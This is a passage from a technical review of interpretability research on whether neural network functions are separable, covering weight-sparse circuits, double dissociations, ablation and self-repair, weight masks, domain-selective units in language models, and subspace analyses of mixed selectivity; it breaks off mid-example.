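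A block's output is still not encapsulated from the blocks it competes with. If two blocks have activations of size 5 and 4, raising the second to 6 silences the first, even though the first block's inputs have not changed.

### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, made separation easier by removing most connections during training. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still perform it with every other node frozen at its mean activation. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary models that predicted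 text equally well.

In the quotation-mark circuit, one unit detects an opening quotation mark and another indicates its type. An attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string. The circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Any of the other 32 that lead into the circuit could bring in outside information, but there are few enough that a researcher could test each one.

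Gao and colleagues did not run that test. They showed that the circuits are sufficient, because the model still performs each task with everything else frozen. They also showed that the circuits are necessary, because deleting them badly damages performance. Freezing the rest of the model shows that a circuit can work without outside information, but not that outside information has no effect on it. Suppose a network answers "round" when s + 0.8z exceeds 0.5, where s is 1 for round objects and 0 for square ones, and z is an outside unit that normally equals s. With z frozen at its mean of 0.5, the sum is 1.4 for round objects and 0.4 for square ones, so the network classifies both correctly. Swapping in z = 1 for a square object raises the sum to 0.8, and the network wrongly answers "round".

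Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect check and recommend a form of causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with those from other inputs wherever the proposed explanation implies that this should make no difference. A later replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduces their main results but presents evidence that the circuits do not match the full model's computations.

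Units outside a circuit also affect it in another model. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) extracted circuits for 16 story prompts and divided the probability of the expected word without the rest of the network by its probability with the rest included. With 20 units per circuit, this ratio averaged 1.01. An average near 1 doesn't establish that the circuits are isolated, because the ratio can exceed 1 when outside units normally suppress the word, and such cases can offset ratios below 1.

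One circuit that Gao and colleagues describe clearly fails a test of encapsulation. It determines whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two by estimating how deeply the list is nested. An encapsulated component would use only the brackets of the current list, but this circuit averages a signal from open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make the model treat a flat list as nested, and it did. They also predicted that a very long nested list would dilute the average, and the full model did close such lists with too few brackets. Ordinary dense models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists.

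## Testing whether functions can be damaged separately

The obvious way to test whether two functions of a network are separable is to ablate a component and see which abilities the network loses. Neuropsychologists reason the same way about patients with brain damage, and in debating the method they identified most of the problems that now affect the test in artificial networks.

### What a second dissociation adds

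If damage impairs task A but spares task B, the result is a single dissociation. This does not show that the damaged part works only on A. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, give the example of someone with a damaged knee who walks normally but struggles to run. Both use the knee, but running demands more of it. Similarly, ablating some of a network's units might stop it multiplying but not adding, only because multiplication is harder.

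In a double dissociation, one kind of damage impairs function A but spares B, and another impairs B but spares A. A difference in difficulty alone cannot explain both results, because if A were just harder than B, any damage that impaired B would also impair A.

*Connectionist Neuropsychology* (Bullinaria, 2005) describes a classic example from reading. One patient, KT, could read every regular word and every made-up word, but only 47% of irregular words. Another, WB, could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. Some psychologists inferred that people have one system for looking up familiar words and another for applying the rules of spelling.

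It isn't enough for each patient to be worse at a different task. Suppose two tasks draw on a single resource. Accuracy on task 1 falls steadily as the resource shrinks, while task 2 survives until half of it has gone and then collapses:

| Share of the resource lost | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 100% |
| 70% | 30% | 0% |

The patient who lost 40% does worse on task 1 than on task 2, and the patient who lost 70% does worse on task 2 than on task 1, even though both tasks use the same resource. Bullinaria calls this a resource artefact. It can be recognised by comparing the two patients, because the one with more damage is worse at both tasks. If both tasks improve with more of the resource, the patient with more of it left cannot do worse than the other on either task. A convincing double dissociation therefore requires each patient to do better than the other on one task,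 as KT and WB do. In a network, damage to part X must impair task A more than damage to part Y does, and the reverse must hold for task B.

### Double dissociations without matching components

Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, obtained a double dissociation between concrete and abstract words in a network with no separate component for either. According to Bullinaria, the network learned to pronounce 40 words by turning letters into meanings and meanings into sounds. A group of "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning units and helped them settle on the exact meaning. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract ones.

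Removing the feed-forward connections from the letters mainly impaired the reading of abstract words, while removing the recurrent connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired the reading of concrete words. Patients show both patterns, with one reading 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones, and another reading 55% and 36%. Both kinds of word used both sets of connections. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that concrete words have more features, so they made better use of the recurrent connections and depended less on the feed-forward ones.

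Bullinaria replies that the only disagreement is over the word "module", since the two sets of connections do different jobs and damaging them unsurprisingly has different effects. That seems right, but it limits what a double dissociation can establish. It shows that the damaged parts contribute differently to the two tasks, but not that each task has its own part. In Plaut's network, one set of connections finds a meaning and the other cleans it up.

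Chance can also produce opposite deficits. Malharin and colleagues trained ten copies of a simpler reading network, made ten duplicates of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. Damage to the connections from letters to meanings usually impaired abstract words more than concrete words, but at every level of damage some of the 100 networks showed the opposite pattern. Counting any two networks with opposite deficits as a double dissociation is a lenient standard, although researchers have often drawn similar conclusions from pairs of patients.

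*Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* argues that results like these are just the two tails of a bell curve. Suppose random damage hurts abstract words by 5 points more than concrete words on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. About 16% of cases will then hurt concrete words more, and picking one case from each tail would give a double dissociation. Researchers who study networks can avoid this by repeating each kind of damage many times and comparing the averages. They also need large enough networks. Bullinaria warns that losing a single unit in a small network can have a large effect in an arbitrary direction, and that most of the double dissociations turn into single ones as the network grows.

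Damaging a part can have a perfectly repeatable effect that still misleads us about what the part does. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, simulated the 3,510 transistors of the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers. They removed transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of three video games. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing some of the others stopped only one game, which could be misread as evidence that the chip has transistors specific to Donkey Kong or Space Invaders.

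Jonas and Kording call that reading "grossly misleading", because the transistors form circuits for simple operations, such as adding bits. A transistor might seem specific to Donkey Kong because, of the three games, only Donkey Kong uses its circuit while starting up, but a fourth game might use it too. They suggest the results would have meant more if the processor could have repeated a single operation. For neural networks, this is a reason to choose tasks that isolate an operation and to test a supposedly dedicated component on many other tasks. Chater concludes more generally that double dissociation is not a reliable rule for uncovering cognitive structure, so researchers have to judge each case on its merits.

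### Self-repair and random ablations

In a language model, other components can hide the effect of an ablation by compensating for it, which is called self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* reports that ablating one attention layer made another compensate, even in models trained without dropout.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair for single attention heads in Pythia-1B, using a million tokens of text. The method starts with the head's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the next token's score without passing through later components. It compares this with how much the score changes when the researcher ablates the head and lets later components respond. If the ablation removes a direct effect of 2 but the score falls by only 0.5, later components have made up the other 1.5. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but a small but noticeable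 drop in the score remained.

Self-repair can hide a component's role in a function, and it can also create a double dissociation. Suppose components X and Y both contribute to tasks A and B, but the network has backups only for X's work on B and Y's work on A. Ablating X then impairs only A, and ablating Y impairs only B. This shows that A and B can be damaged separately, but it would be wrong to conclude that X normally does nothing for B. Measuring direct effects in the intact network, or ablating the backups too, would reveal that both components contribute to both tasks.

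Random ablations help researchers avoid attributing damage to the loss of a particular component when almost any ablation would cause it. Suppose that ablating a chosen 2% of units lowers accuracy by 20 points on task A and 5 on task B, while ablating a random 2% lowers it by 18 points on A and 4 on B. Then A is the more fragile task, and the choice of units accounts for only 2 points on A and 1 on B. The random units should match the chosen ones in number, and ideally in layer and typical activation. Researchers should also draw several random sets, because any one of them may be unusual.

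### Finding the weights that a function needs

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) looked for separable functions in the weights instead of the units. They argued that units can simply pass signals along, so several functions can share the same units even when they use different weights for their computations.

They first trained a network on a whole task and froze its weights. They then trained a mask on one part of the task, such as addition. The mask multiplies each weight by 1 (keep) or 0 (remove), so it can delete weights but cannot adjust them. For each weight i, training adjusts a number lᵢ that sets the probability of keeping the weight, and it minimises

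loss = error on the chosen function + α Σ lᵢ

The second term pushes every probability down, so the mask keeps a weight only if removing it would increase the error. The researchers inverted the mask, removing only the weights it had kept, to test whether another function depends on them.

In one experiment, networks learned to add and multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the answer. Both operations used the same input and output units, and an extra input indicated which one to perform. In the other, networks calculated two sums, a + b and c + d, with separate input and output units for each. An efficient network could use the same weights for both sums.

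The masks worked as intended. With only the addition weights in place, a feedforward network scored 100% on addition and 0% on multiplication. With only the multiplication weights, it scored 1% on addition and 100% on multiplication. The table shows what happened with inverted masks, for this network and for an LSTM, a type of recurrent network:

| Network | Function whose weights were removed | Accuracy on that function | Accuracy on the other function |
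|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Addition | 13% | 69% (multiplication) |
| Feedforward | Multiplication | 17% | 20% (addition) |
| LSTM | Addition | 2% | 6% (multiplication) |
| LSTM | Multiplication | 2% | 1% (addition) |
| Feedforward | a + b | 20% | 94% (c + d) |
| Feedforward | c + d | 21% | 92% (a + b) |
| LSTM | a + b | 2% | 100% (c + d) |
| LSTM | c + d | 2% | 99% (a + b) |

Addition and multiplication relied on partly different weights, especially in the hidden layers, but they also shared many. Multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition, and removing the weights for multiplication ruined addition too. The two sums, by contrast, used almost completely separate weights, which means the networks had learned addition twice.

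So the clean double dissociation appeared between two copies of one function, not between two different functions. Csordás and colleagues conclude that weight sharing depends more on whether functions have the same inputs and outputs than on how similar the functions are. Even if ablating two parts of a network causes separate impairments, the parts may therefore perform the same operation.

Having separate input and output weights explains only some of the separation. When the researchers restored all the input and output weights that the full task needed and inverted the masks only in the hidden layers, the LSTM scored 16% on the sum whose hidden-layer weights they had removed and at least 97% on the other. They also checked that the method can detect shared weights. After they copied the input and output weights of one sum over those of the other, the masks for the two sums overlapped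 almost perfectly in the hidden layers.

In another check, networks with inverted hidden-layer masks and no masks on the input and output layers scored around 90% on both sums, even the one whose hidden weights were missing. The networks therefore seem to contain several subnetworks that can each compute the same sum. A mask identifies one set of weights that is sufficient for a function, but there may be others.

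Csordás and colleagues also applied masks to image classifiers. They trained a mask on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, which removed any weights that only the missing class needed. In a simple convolutional network, accuracy on the missing class fell by 40% to 60%, while other classes lost little. For example, the network misclassified aeroplanes as birds and ships, which also tend to have blue backgrounds. The method probably exaggerates this effect. When the training pictures include no aeroplanes, every answer of "aeroplane" is a mistake, so training favours removing weights that support that answer.

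### Reasoning domains in large language models

Two studies from August 2026 looked for separable functions in language models, and their results seem to conflict. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. They sorted the tasks into four domains that depend on different brain networks in people: language (8 tasks), formal reasoning such as arithmetic, logic and code (20), physical reasoning (9) and social reasoning (9).

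Each task consists of pairs of similar problems with different answers. One physical problem asks whether a hollow rubber duck floats in a bath, and its partner asks about a heavy iron chain in a swimming pool. For every unit in the feed-forward blocks, the researchers calculated

attribution = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

where the gradient measures how much a small change in the unit would affect the model's preference for the correct answer. This method, called attribution patching, estimates the effect of an interchange intervention on every unit at once. A unit scores highly only if it distinguishes the two problems and the answer depends on it.

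Han and colleagues listed the top 0.1% of units for each task. The average overlap (Jaccard similarity) was 12.9% between two lists from the same domain and 3.0% between two lists from different domains. This means that lists from the same domain shared about 23% of their units, and lists from different domains about 6%, which is still nearly 60 times what two random lists would share.

The researchers then carried out the interventions. They took the units listed for one task and, while the model worked on a different task, gave them the values they would have had on that task's alternative problem. For example, units chosen for problems about melting would receive their "iron chain" values while the model answered the question about the duck. On average, accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains:

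| Domain of the chosen units | Drop on other tasks in that domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

For language, formal reasoning and physical reasoning, this is a good double dissociation. It is averaged over many tasks and appears in all six models. Units from other domains are also a stronger control than random units, because they are equal in number and have been shown to matter for something. The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant.

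The drops were large partly because the intervention gives the model misleading information as well as removing the correct information. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, replacing activations with their means lowered accuracy within a domain by only 1.8 to 8.0 points, and setting them to zero lowered it by 1.5 to 8.5 points. The effects were still larger within a domain than across domains, but the model could evidently do most of its reasoning without these units, either because other units perform the same function or because self-repair compensates for the loss.

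The method also misses some of the units that domains might share. A unit that is equally active for the duck and the chain has an attribution of zero, however much the model depends on it, and swapping its values would change nothing. Units that parse the question or format the answer could easily behave this way. The experiment therefore shows that domains differ in the units that determine which answer the model gives, but it doesn't show how much of the remaining processing they share.

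Separation was also strongest among the highest-ranked units. Taking the top 5% instead of the top 0.1% raised the overlap between domains to 10.2%, compared with 14.1% within domains. In Qwen2.5-32B, swapping these larger sets lowered accuracy by 43.0 points within a domain and 16.6 points across domains.

Tasks in the same domain tend to share vocabulary and layout, which might explain the results even if the model does not separate reasoning by domain. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template with two worked examples. Han and colleagues checked this by grouping the tasks by how similar their prompts were. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with the four domains, grouping by the best measure of sentence similarity scored 0.39, while grouping by unit overlap scored 0.78. Wording may therefore contribute to the pattern, but it does not explain all of it.

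### Languages and academic subjects

In *Decodable But Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee tested three smaller models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and chose units by their average activity. If M_d is the mean size of a unit's activation on text from domain d, ignoring its sign, then the unit's domain share is

share_d = M_d / (sum of M over all the domains)

With four domains, a unit with no preference has a 25% share for each. Armstrong and colleagues called a unit selective if its highest share exceeded 60%, meaning it was more than 4.5 times as active in that domain as in the other three on average. A 60% share corresponds to a class selectivity index of 0.64.

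They first compared four academic subjects: quantitative subjects, biomedicine, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. None of the 939,008 units in the three models passed 60%, and 99% of them were below 39%. Yet a linear probe could identify a question's subject with more than 85% accuracy, so the models represented the subject in patterns of activity across many units.

When the domains were English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code, 0.65% to 1.14% of units passed the threshold. For each domain, Armstrong and colleagues then set the 2% of units with the highest shares to zero and measured how much the model's loss rose. From this they subtracted the rise caused by zeroing a random set of the same size. Excluding the most active 0.1% of units kept out those that matter for every kind of text.

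Ablating a domain's units raised the loss on that domain by an average of 1.82, 2.19 and 3.37 nats in the three models, and barely changed the loss on other domains. A rise of one nat means that the probability the model gives to the correct token typically falls by a factor of about 2.7. Ablating the Chinese units of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral raised its loss on Chinese by 8.58 nats, which means that this probability typically fell by a factor of about 5,000, while its loss on English rose by 0.013 nats. Ablating the units chosen by LAPE, which also ranks units by activation, had much weaker effects.

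When Armstrong and colleagues ablated subject units, accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1 fell by an average of 0.12 to 0.18 on the units' own subject and 0.03 to 0.08 on the others, after subtracting the random baseline. In one model, the drop on the units' own subject was 2.4 times as large as on the others. They describe the damage as flat, which overstates how even it was. The separation between subjects is far weaker than the separation between languages, but it suggests that functions can be partly separable even when no unit is strongly selective.

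The researchers also tested the models on 150 mathematical word problems written in English:

| Units set to zero | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 37.3% | 40.7% |
| Random | 36.0% | 29.3% | 34.0% |
| Code | 18.7% | 5.3% | 18.0% |
| English | 37.3% | 16.0% | 32.0% |
| Spanish | 32.0% | 29.3% | 30.7% |
| Chinese | 34.7% | 19.3% | 34.7% |

Ablating the code units lowered scores on the mathematics problems by 16 to 24 points compared with the random ablation. In two of the three models, ablating the English units hardly changed the scores, although the problems were in English. "Code units" is too narrow a name, as "Donkey Kong transistor" was, because the units looked specific to code on the four text collections but this fifth test showed that mathematics also depends on them.

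Smaller differences in the table are weaker evidence. With 150 questions, each score has a standard error of about 4 points, and the researchers used only one random set, which raised Qwen's score by 5.3 points. They presume that Llama's training data contained more Chinese mathematics, and suggest that this is why ablating the Chinese units lowered Llama's score.

### Whether the two studies conflict

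Armstrong and colleagues conclude that concentrated, separable groups of units form only where the training data already fall into groups with different tokens, as English and Chinese do. Han and colleagues, however, found separable units for kinds of reasoning that mostly share one language. The two sets of results are compatible, but Armstrong and colleagues' conclusion that such groups form only in that kind of data is too strong.

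The main reason is that the studies choose units differently. Suppose a unit outputs 2 when an object floats, 0 when it sinks, and 1 on every social problem. If half the objects float, its mean activation is 1 in both domains, so its domain share is no higher for physical problems than for social ones. But the unit distinguishes floating from sinking, so its attribution can be high on physical problems but is zero on social ones. Armstrong and colleagues' method would therefore miss this unit, while Han and colleagues' would find it. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that gradient-based methods might reveal other units.

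Han and colleagues' ranking always produces a top 0.1%, even if those units are barely specialised, so the evidence has to come from the overlaps and interventions. A fixed threshold, by contrast, can leave no units on the list, as the 60% threshold did here.

The studies also differ in their domains. Han and colleagues' domains are closer to operations, such as making a verb agree with its subject or adding two numbers, while Armstrong and colleagues' subjects are closer to topics, such as anatomy or law. A model can answer questions about both anatomy and law by recalling a fact and choosing a letter, so one would expect less separation between the subjects. The studies agree where they overlap. Han and colleagues found that arithmetic and code tasks share many units, and Armstrong and colleagues found that mathematics depends on code units.

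The effect of model size is harder to assess. The smallest model in Han and colleagues' main experiments is more than three times as large as the biggest one Armstrong and colleagues tested. In GPT-2, which has only 124 million parameters, Han and colleagues found that language was separate from the rest, but the three kinds of reasoning were not separate from one another. GPT-2 also failed almost all the reasoning problems, so it may have had no reasoning to separate. In models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, the degree of separation shows no clear trend with size.

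Han and colleagues' results count against the word "only" more strongly in some domains than in others. Formal problems contain digits, logical symbols and code, so their tokens differ from those of ordinary text. The comparison between physical and social reasoning is a better test because both use everyday English. Physical reasoning passed, though with a much smaller ratio than language or formal reasoning, and social reasoning did not reach significance. Applying both ways of choosing units to the same tasks in the same models would show how much of the disagreement is due to method.

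### Why separable damage does not establish encapsulation

A component can pass a damage test, which measures what the component affects, and still fail an encapsulation test, which measures what influences it.

A network could combine the shape detector A = ReLU(p − q), where q carries colour, with a unit C that copies q and supplies the network's answer about colour. Setting A to zero ruins only the answer about shape, and setting C to zero ruins only the answer about colour, because A reads q rather than C. This is a perfect double dissociation, but A still has a leakage of 0.75 from the colour pathway. Ablating q would damage both functions, so the result also depends on where the researcher intervenes.

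Conversely, an early edge detector may be encapsulated from everything outside its own patch of the image, but damaging it can impair both shape and face recognition.

Han and colleagues found many language units in the early layers and few units for the other domains there. They suggest that the model first parses the text and then passes the result to the units that reason about it. If so, the physical-reasoning units depend on language processing and are not encapsulated from it, even though swapping the top language units lowered accuracy in other domains by less than half a point. Checking this would require running the encapsulation test on the physical-reasoning units, with the language units as the source of outside information.

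## Whether modules must line up with single neurons

Suppose a layer carries two independent variables, shape (s = 1 for round, −1 for square) and colour (c = 1 for red, −1 for blue), but each of its two units mixes them:

V₁ = (s + c)/√2

V₂ = (s − c)/√2

Later layers recover the shape as (V₁ + V₂)/√2, which equals s, and the colour as (V₁ − V₂)/√2, which equals c. Setting V₁ to zero changes the shape reading to (s − c)/2 and the colour reading to (c − s)/2, so both are right when s and c differ and both are zero when they match. If the network guesses whenever a reading is zero, its accuracy falls from 100% to 75% on both shape and colour. Setting V₂ to zero lowers both accuracies by the same amount.

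Removing the direction (V₁ + V₂)/√2, by subtracting the part of the activation vector that lies along it, leaves the units at c/√2 and −c/√2. The shape reading is then always zero, but the colour reading is still c. Removing (V₁ − V₂)/√2 instead makes the colour reading zero and leaves the shape reading unchanged. Removing directions therefore produces a perfect double dissociation, which removing single units does not.

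Units like V₁ and V₂ have mixed selectivity, meaning their responses depend on several variables at once. A researcher who ablated only single units would conclude that this layer doesn't separate shape from colour. That conclusion is correct if a module has to be a set of units, but shape and colour are still separable, because one can damage either without damaging the other.

### When separate units cost less energy

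Some networks develop units that respond to one variable each, and others develop mixed units. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, work out when each arrangement is optimal. They study a linear autoencoder, a network that encodes some variables in a layer of units and then reconstructs them exactly, using linear operations for both steps. Activations cannot be negative, which is also true of firing rates and of ReLU units. Among all the networks that meet these conditions, the best one minimises

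mean of (z₁² + z₂² + …) + λ × (sum of squared weights)

where the z's are the activations and λ sets the cost of the weights. Dorrell and colleagues call the result modular if each unit depends on at most one variable. Such a unit is invariant to all the other variables, but this definition does not cover encapsulation.

A simplified case shows what decides the outcome. Let s₁ be an object's size and s₂ its brightness, and suppose that they are uncorrelated, have means of zero, and never fall below −1. Two separate units could compute s₁ + 1 and s₂ + 1, where 1 is the smallest constant that prevents negative activations. A mixed unit would compute s₁ + s₂ + b. A unit's average squared activation is its variance plus the square of its constant. The variances add up to the same total in both arrangements, so only the constants matter:

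| Arrangement | Lowest value before adding the constant | Energy from the constants |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate units | −1 for each | 1² + 1² = 2 |
| Mixed unit, when some objects are both smallest and darkest | −2 | 2² = 4 |
| Mixed unit, when no object comes close to being both | −1.2 | 1.2² = 1.44 |

Separate units are more efficient if both variables can reach their minima together. If the lowest sum of the two variables is only −1.2, the mixed unit is more efficient, and the two arrangements are equally efficient when the lowest sum is about −1.41. One mixed unit cannot encode both variables, so the comparison applies to a unit in a larger layer where other units carry the missing information.

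The general theorem covers any number of variables, any weights and correlated variables. It is based on comparing every mixed unit with separate units for the same variables. The best network is modular if the separate units use less energy in every comparison, but it contains mixed units if even one mixed unit uses less. Correlations matter because a mixed unit uses less energy when its inputs tend to cancel. The value of λ makes no difference.

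With two variables, one can check the condition by plotting each object as a point and imagining a rubber band stretched around all the points. The minima and the correlation define an ellipse, and the best network is modular exactly when the rubber band encloses that ellipse. In the example, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1. A square of data with all four corners encloses the circle, but cutting off the corner where the sum falls below −1.2 brings the boundary to within 0.85 of the centre, inside the circle.

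A single data point can therefore change whether each unit encodes only one variable. Dorrell and colleagues built two datasets that differed by one point near a corner. Every unit in the best network encoded one variable when the point was included, but some units encoded a mix of variables when it was left out. Across many other datasets, the condition predicted which networks would be modular, while a measure of statistical dependence between the variables did not. Variables can be strongly correlated and still get separate units, as long as every combination of their extreme values sometimes occurs.

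This sensitivity to single points comes partly from requiring exact reconstruction. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed some reconstruction error in exchange for lower energy, very rare points no longer affected the network's solution.

### Tests in nonlinear networks

Dorrell and colleagues found the same pattern in networks that their theorem does not cover. In one test, a ReLU network was given images with a single bright pixel and had to identify which of nine regions contained it and which of nine positions it occupied within that region. When the two answers were independent, the hidden units separated them, but only if training also penalised large activations and weights. Leaving out images from the corners of the 9-by-9 table of possible answers made the units much more mixed, but leaving out those on the diagonal did not. Correlating the answers while keeping every combination possible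 caused less mixing than removing corners, even when both changes made the answers equally dependent.

An autoencoder trained on realistic images gave similar results, as did recurrent networks trained to imitate other networks. For recurrent networks that generate two waves, the missing corners can be worked out by hand. If the second wave has twice the frequency of the first, it peaks whenever the first is at its lowest, so the two never reach −1 together. The lowest value of their sum, cos θ + cos 2θ, is −1.125, which gives a mixed unit a cost of about 1.27 in the simplified calculation, against 2 for separate units. Dorrell and colleagues prove that linear recurrent networks mix the waves when one frequency is a multiple of the other, and separate them when the ratio is irrational.

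The theory may also explain a disagreement about grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves around. In one experiment, the grid pattern shifted towards rewards, so the cells mixed position with reward. That experiment fixed the possible reward locations for the day, which made many combinations of position and reward impossible. In another experiment, which included periods with randomly placed rewards, the cells coded only position. Dorrell and colleagues trained recurrent networks on rooms with fixed rewards and rooms with random ones, and separate units coded position and reward unless every room had fixed rewards.

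None of this gives much reason to expect each unit in a language model's residual stream to encode a single variable. Activations there can be negative. The theorem also assumes more units than variables, but under superposition there would be more features than units.

### Useful and apparent mixed selectivity

Saving energy is one possible reason for mixed selectivity, but the usual explanation in neuroscience is that mixed units make later calculations easier. Suppose s and c are each 0 or 1 and a later unit must compute their exclusive-or. No weighted sum of s and c equals the exclusive-or, but if the network also has a mixed unit B = ReLU(s + c − 1), the weighted sum s + c − 2B equals it in all four cases. The mixing is part of this computation, so it does not mean that the network failed to separate two functions.

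A unit can also look mixed because the researcher left out a variable. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each unit encoded the position of just one object. The units for the third object seemed to respond to both of the others if the experimenter knew about only those two, because the positions were correlated. A collar detector can look selective for dogs for the same reason, since collars and dogs tend to appear together.

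### Units, rotations and linear maps

The V₁ and V₂ example shows that modules can exist in directions when they do not exist in units, but not whether trained networks contain such modules. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, look for them at three levels:

- A permutation only reorders the units, so each function must have its own set of units.
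- A rotation allows new axes in any direction, provided that they are at right angles to one another.
- A bounded linear map also allows axes at other angles and can stretch some directions more than others. The bound limits the condition number, which is the greatest stretch divided by the smallest. A rotation has a condition number of 1.

Every permutation that passes corresponds to a rotation that passes, and every rotation is also a bounded linear map. V₁ and V₂ fail at the first level and pass at the second.

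Some layers need a linear map that is not a rotation. Suppose u₁ = s + c and u₂ = c, where s encodes shape and c encodes colour, and the network reads shape from u₁ − u₂ and colour from u₂. Erasing shape alone requires changing the activations along the direction (1, 0), and erasing colour alone requires changing them along (1, 1). These directions are 45 degrees apart, so no rotation can make both of them axes. A linear map can make u₁ − u₂ and u₂ the new coordinates, and either can then be set to zero without changing the other.

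Saha and colleagues divide the new coordinates into a block for each of two tasks and a third block for everything else. They train the map so that a linear readout can perform each task from its own block. They then set one block to zero at every time step, convert back to the original units, and let the network continue. Their double dissociation index is

DDI = max(0, smaller intended drop − larger unintended drop)

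where an intended drop is the loss of accuracy on the task whose block they removed, and an unintended drop is the loss on the other.

For example, they trained ten networks to report either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a context signal. The table gives average accuracy:

| Block set to zero | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
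| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Everything else | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended drops are 36.4 and 31.4 points and the unintended ones are 3.6 and 2.6, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. This is fairly high, because an ablation that reduced one task to guessing between two answers (50% accuracy) and fully spared the other would score only about 0.37. These results came from a linear map, while units and rotations gave indices near zero. Removing the third block harmed both tasks about equally, so the two functions also share part of the network.

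The same networks provide another example of information that a researcher can decode but that the network's accuracy barely depends on. Saha and colleagues found the single direction that best predicted motion and the one that best predicted colour. Each accounted for about three-quarters of the variance in the variable it predicted, but removing either changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

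### Networks that seemed to have no modules

Yang and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent networks on many cognitive tasks and compared how much each unit's activity varied during different tasks. The units formed specialised clusters with some activation functions, but not with tanh, a smooth function that levels off at −1 and 1.

Saha and colleagues trained 256-unit networks on 11 tasks in the same style. Their main comparison is between a task that requires responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and one that requires reporting the stronger of two stimuli. With softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, 74% of units varied at least three times as much in one task as in the other. With tanh, only 30% did. The table gives the double dissociation index for this pair:

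| Level | Softplus | tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Units, ranked by how much they vary in each task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Bounded linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The tanh networks show a clear double dissociation between subspaces but none between sets of units. Searching for a better division of the units raised their index only to 0.08. An answer counted as correct if it fell within 36 degrees of the target, so a network guessing directions would be right a fifth of the time, and the index can be expected to reach at most about 0.75 to 0.8. Relative to that maximum, separation is nearly complete in the softplus networks and partial in the tanh networks.

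Small differences between the levels mean little. In the softplus networks, the linear map scored slightly lower than the rotation. Every rotation is a linear map, so the search had not found the best linear map. The best linear map for the tanh networks may also score higher than 0.47.

Saha and colleagues applied the same three levels to pretrained vision and language models, but tested retrieval instead of damage to behaviour. For the vision models, they rendered photographs in different artistic styles and trained one subspace to represent an image's content and another its style. They then found each image's 99 nearest neighbours in each subspace. With a linear map, neighbours in the style subspace of Swin-Base, a vision transformer, shared the image's style 16 times as often as neighbours in the content subspace did. The ratio was 7 with a rotation and 1.1 with a permutation. In three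 language models, rotations and linear maps also separated grammar from meaning much better than permutations did.

These results show that a subspace can group inputs by one property and largely ignore another, but like a probe's accuracy, they do not involve the model's output. Saha and colleagues write in their abstract that content and style dissociate under ablation, but their main experiments do not remove the content subspace to test whether the model stops recognising objects while still judging textures. They propose that test as a next step. The separation between content and style was also weak in ResNets, a common family of convolutional networks.

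### Whether the map can create the separation

A flexible map might create the separation it is supposed to find. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with no limit on the map and under fairly weak assumptions, for any network and any algorithm that produces the same answers, some map aligns the two. The main reason is that different inputs usually produce different activations, so a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from its activations and insert whatever activations would produce the required answer.

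The problem also occurs in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". Models with random weights could not do this task at all, yet nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on them, meaning that every swap changed the answer as the proposed algorithm predicted. Linear maps approached perfect accuracy only when the model was fully trained.

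Restricting the search to linear maps therefore helps, but it does not remove the problem. Suppose a network does a shape task on some trials and a colour task on others, and a single unit u determines its answer on both. A second unit, v, has no effect on the output:

| | u | v | u − v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape trials | s | s | 0 |
| Colour trials | c | 0 | c |

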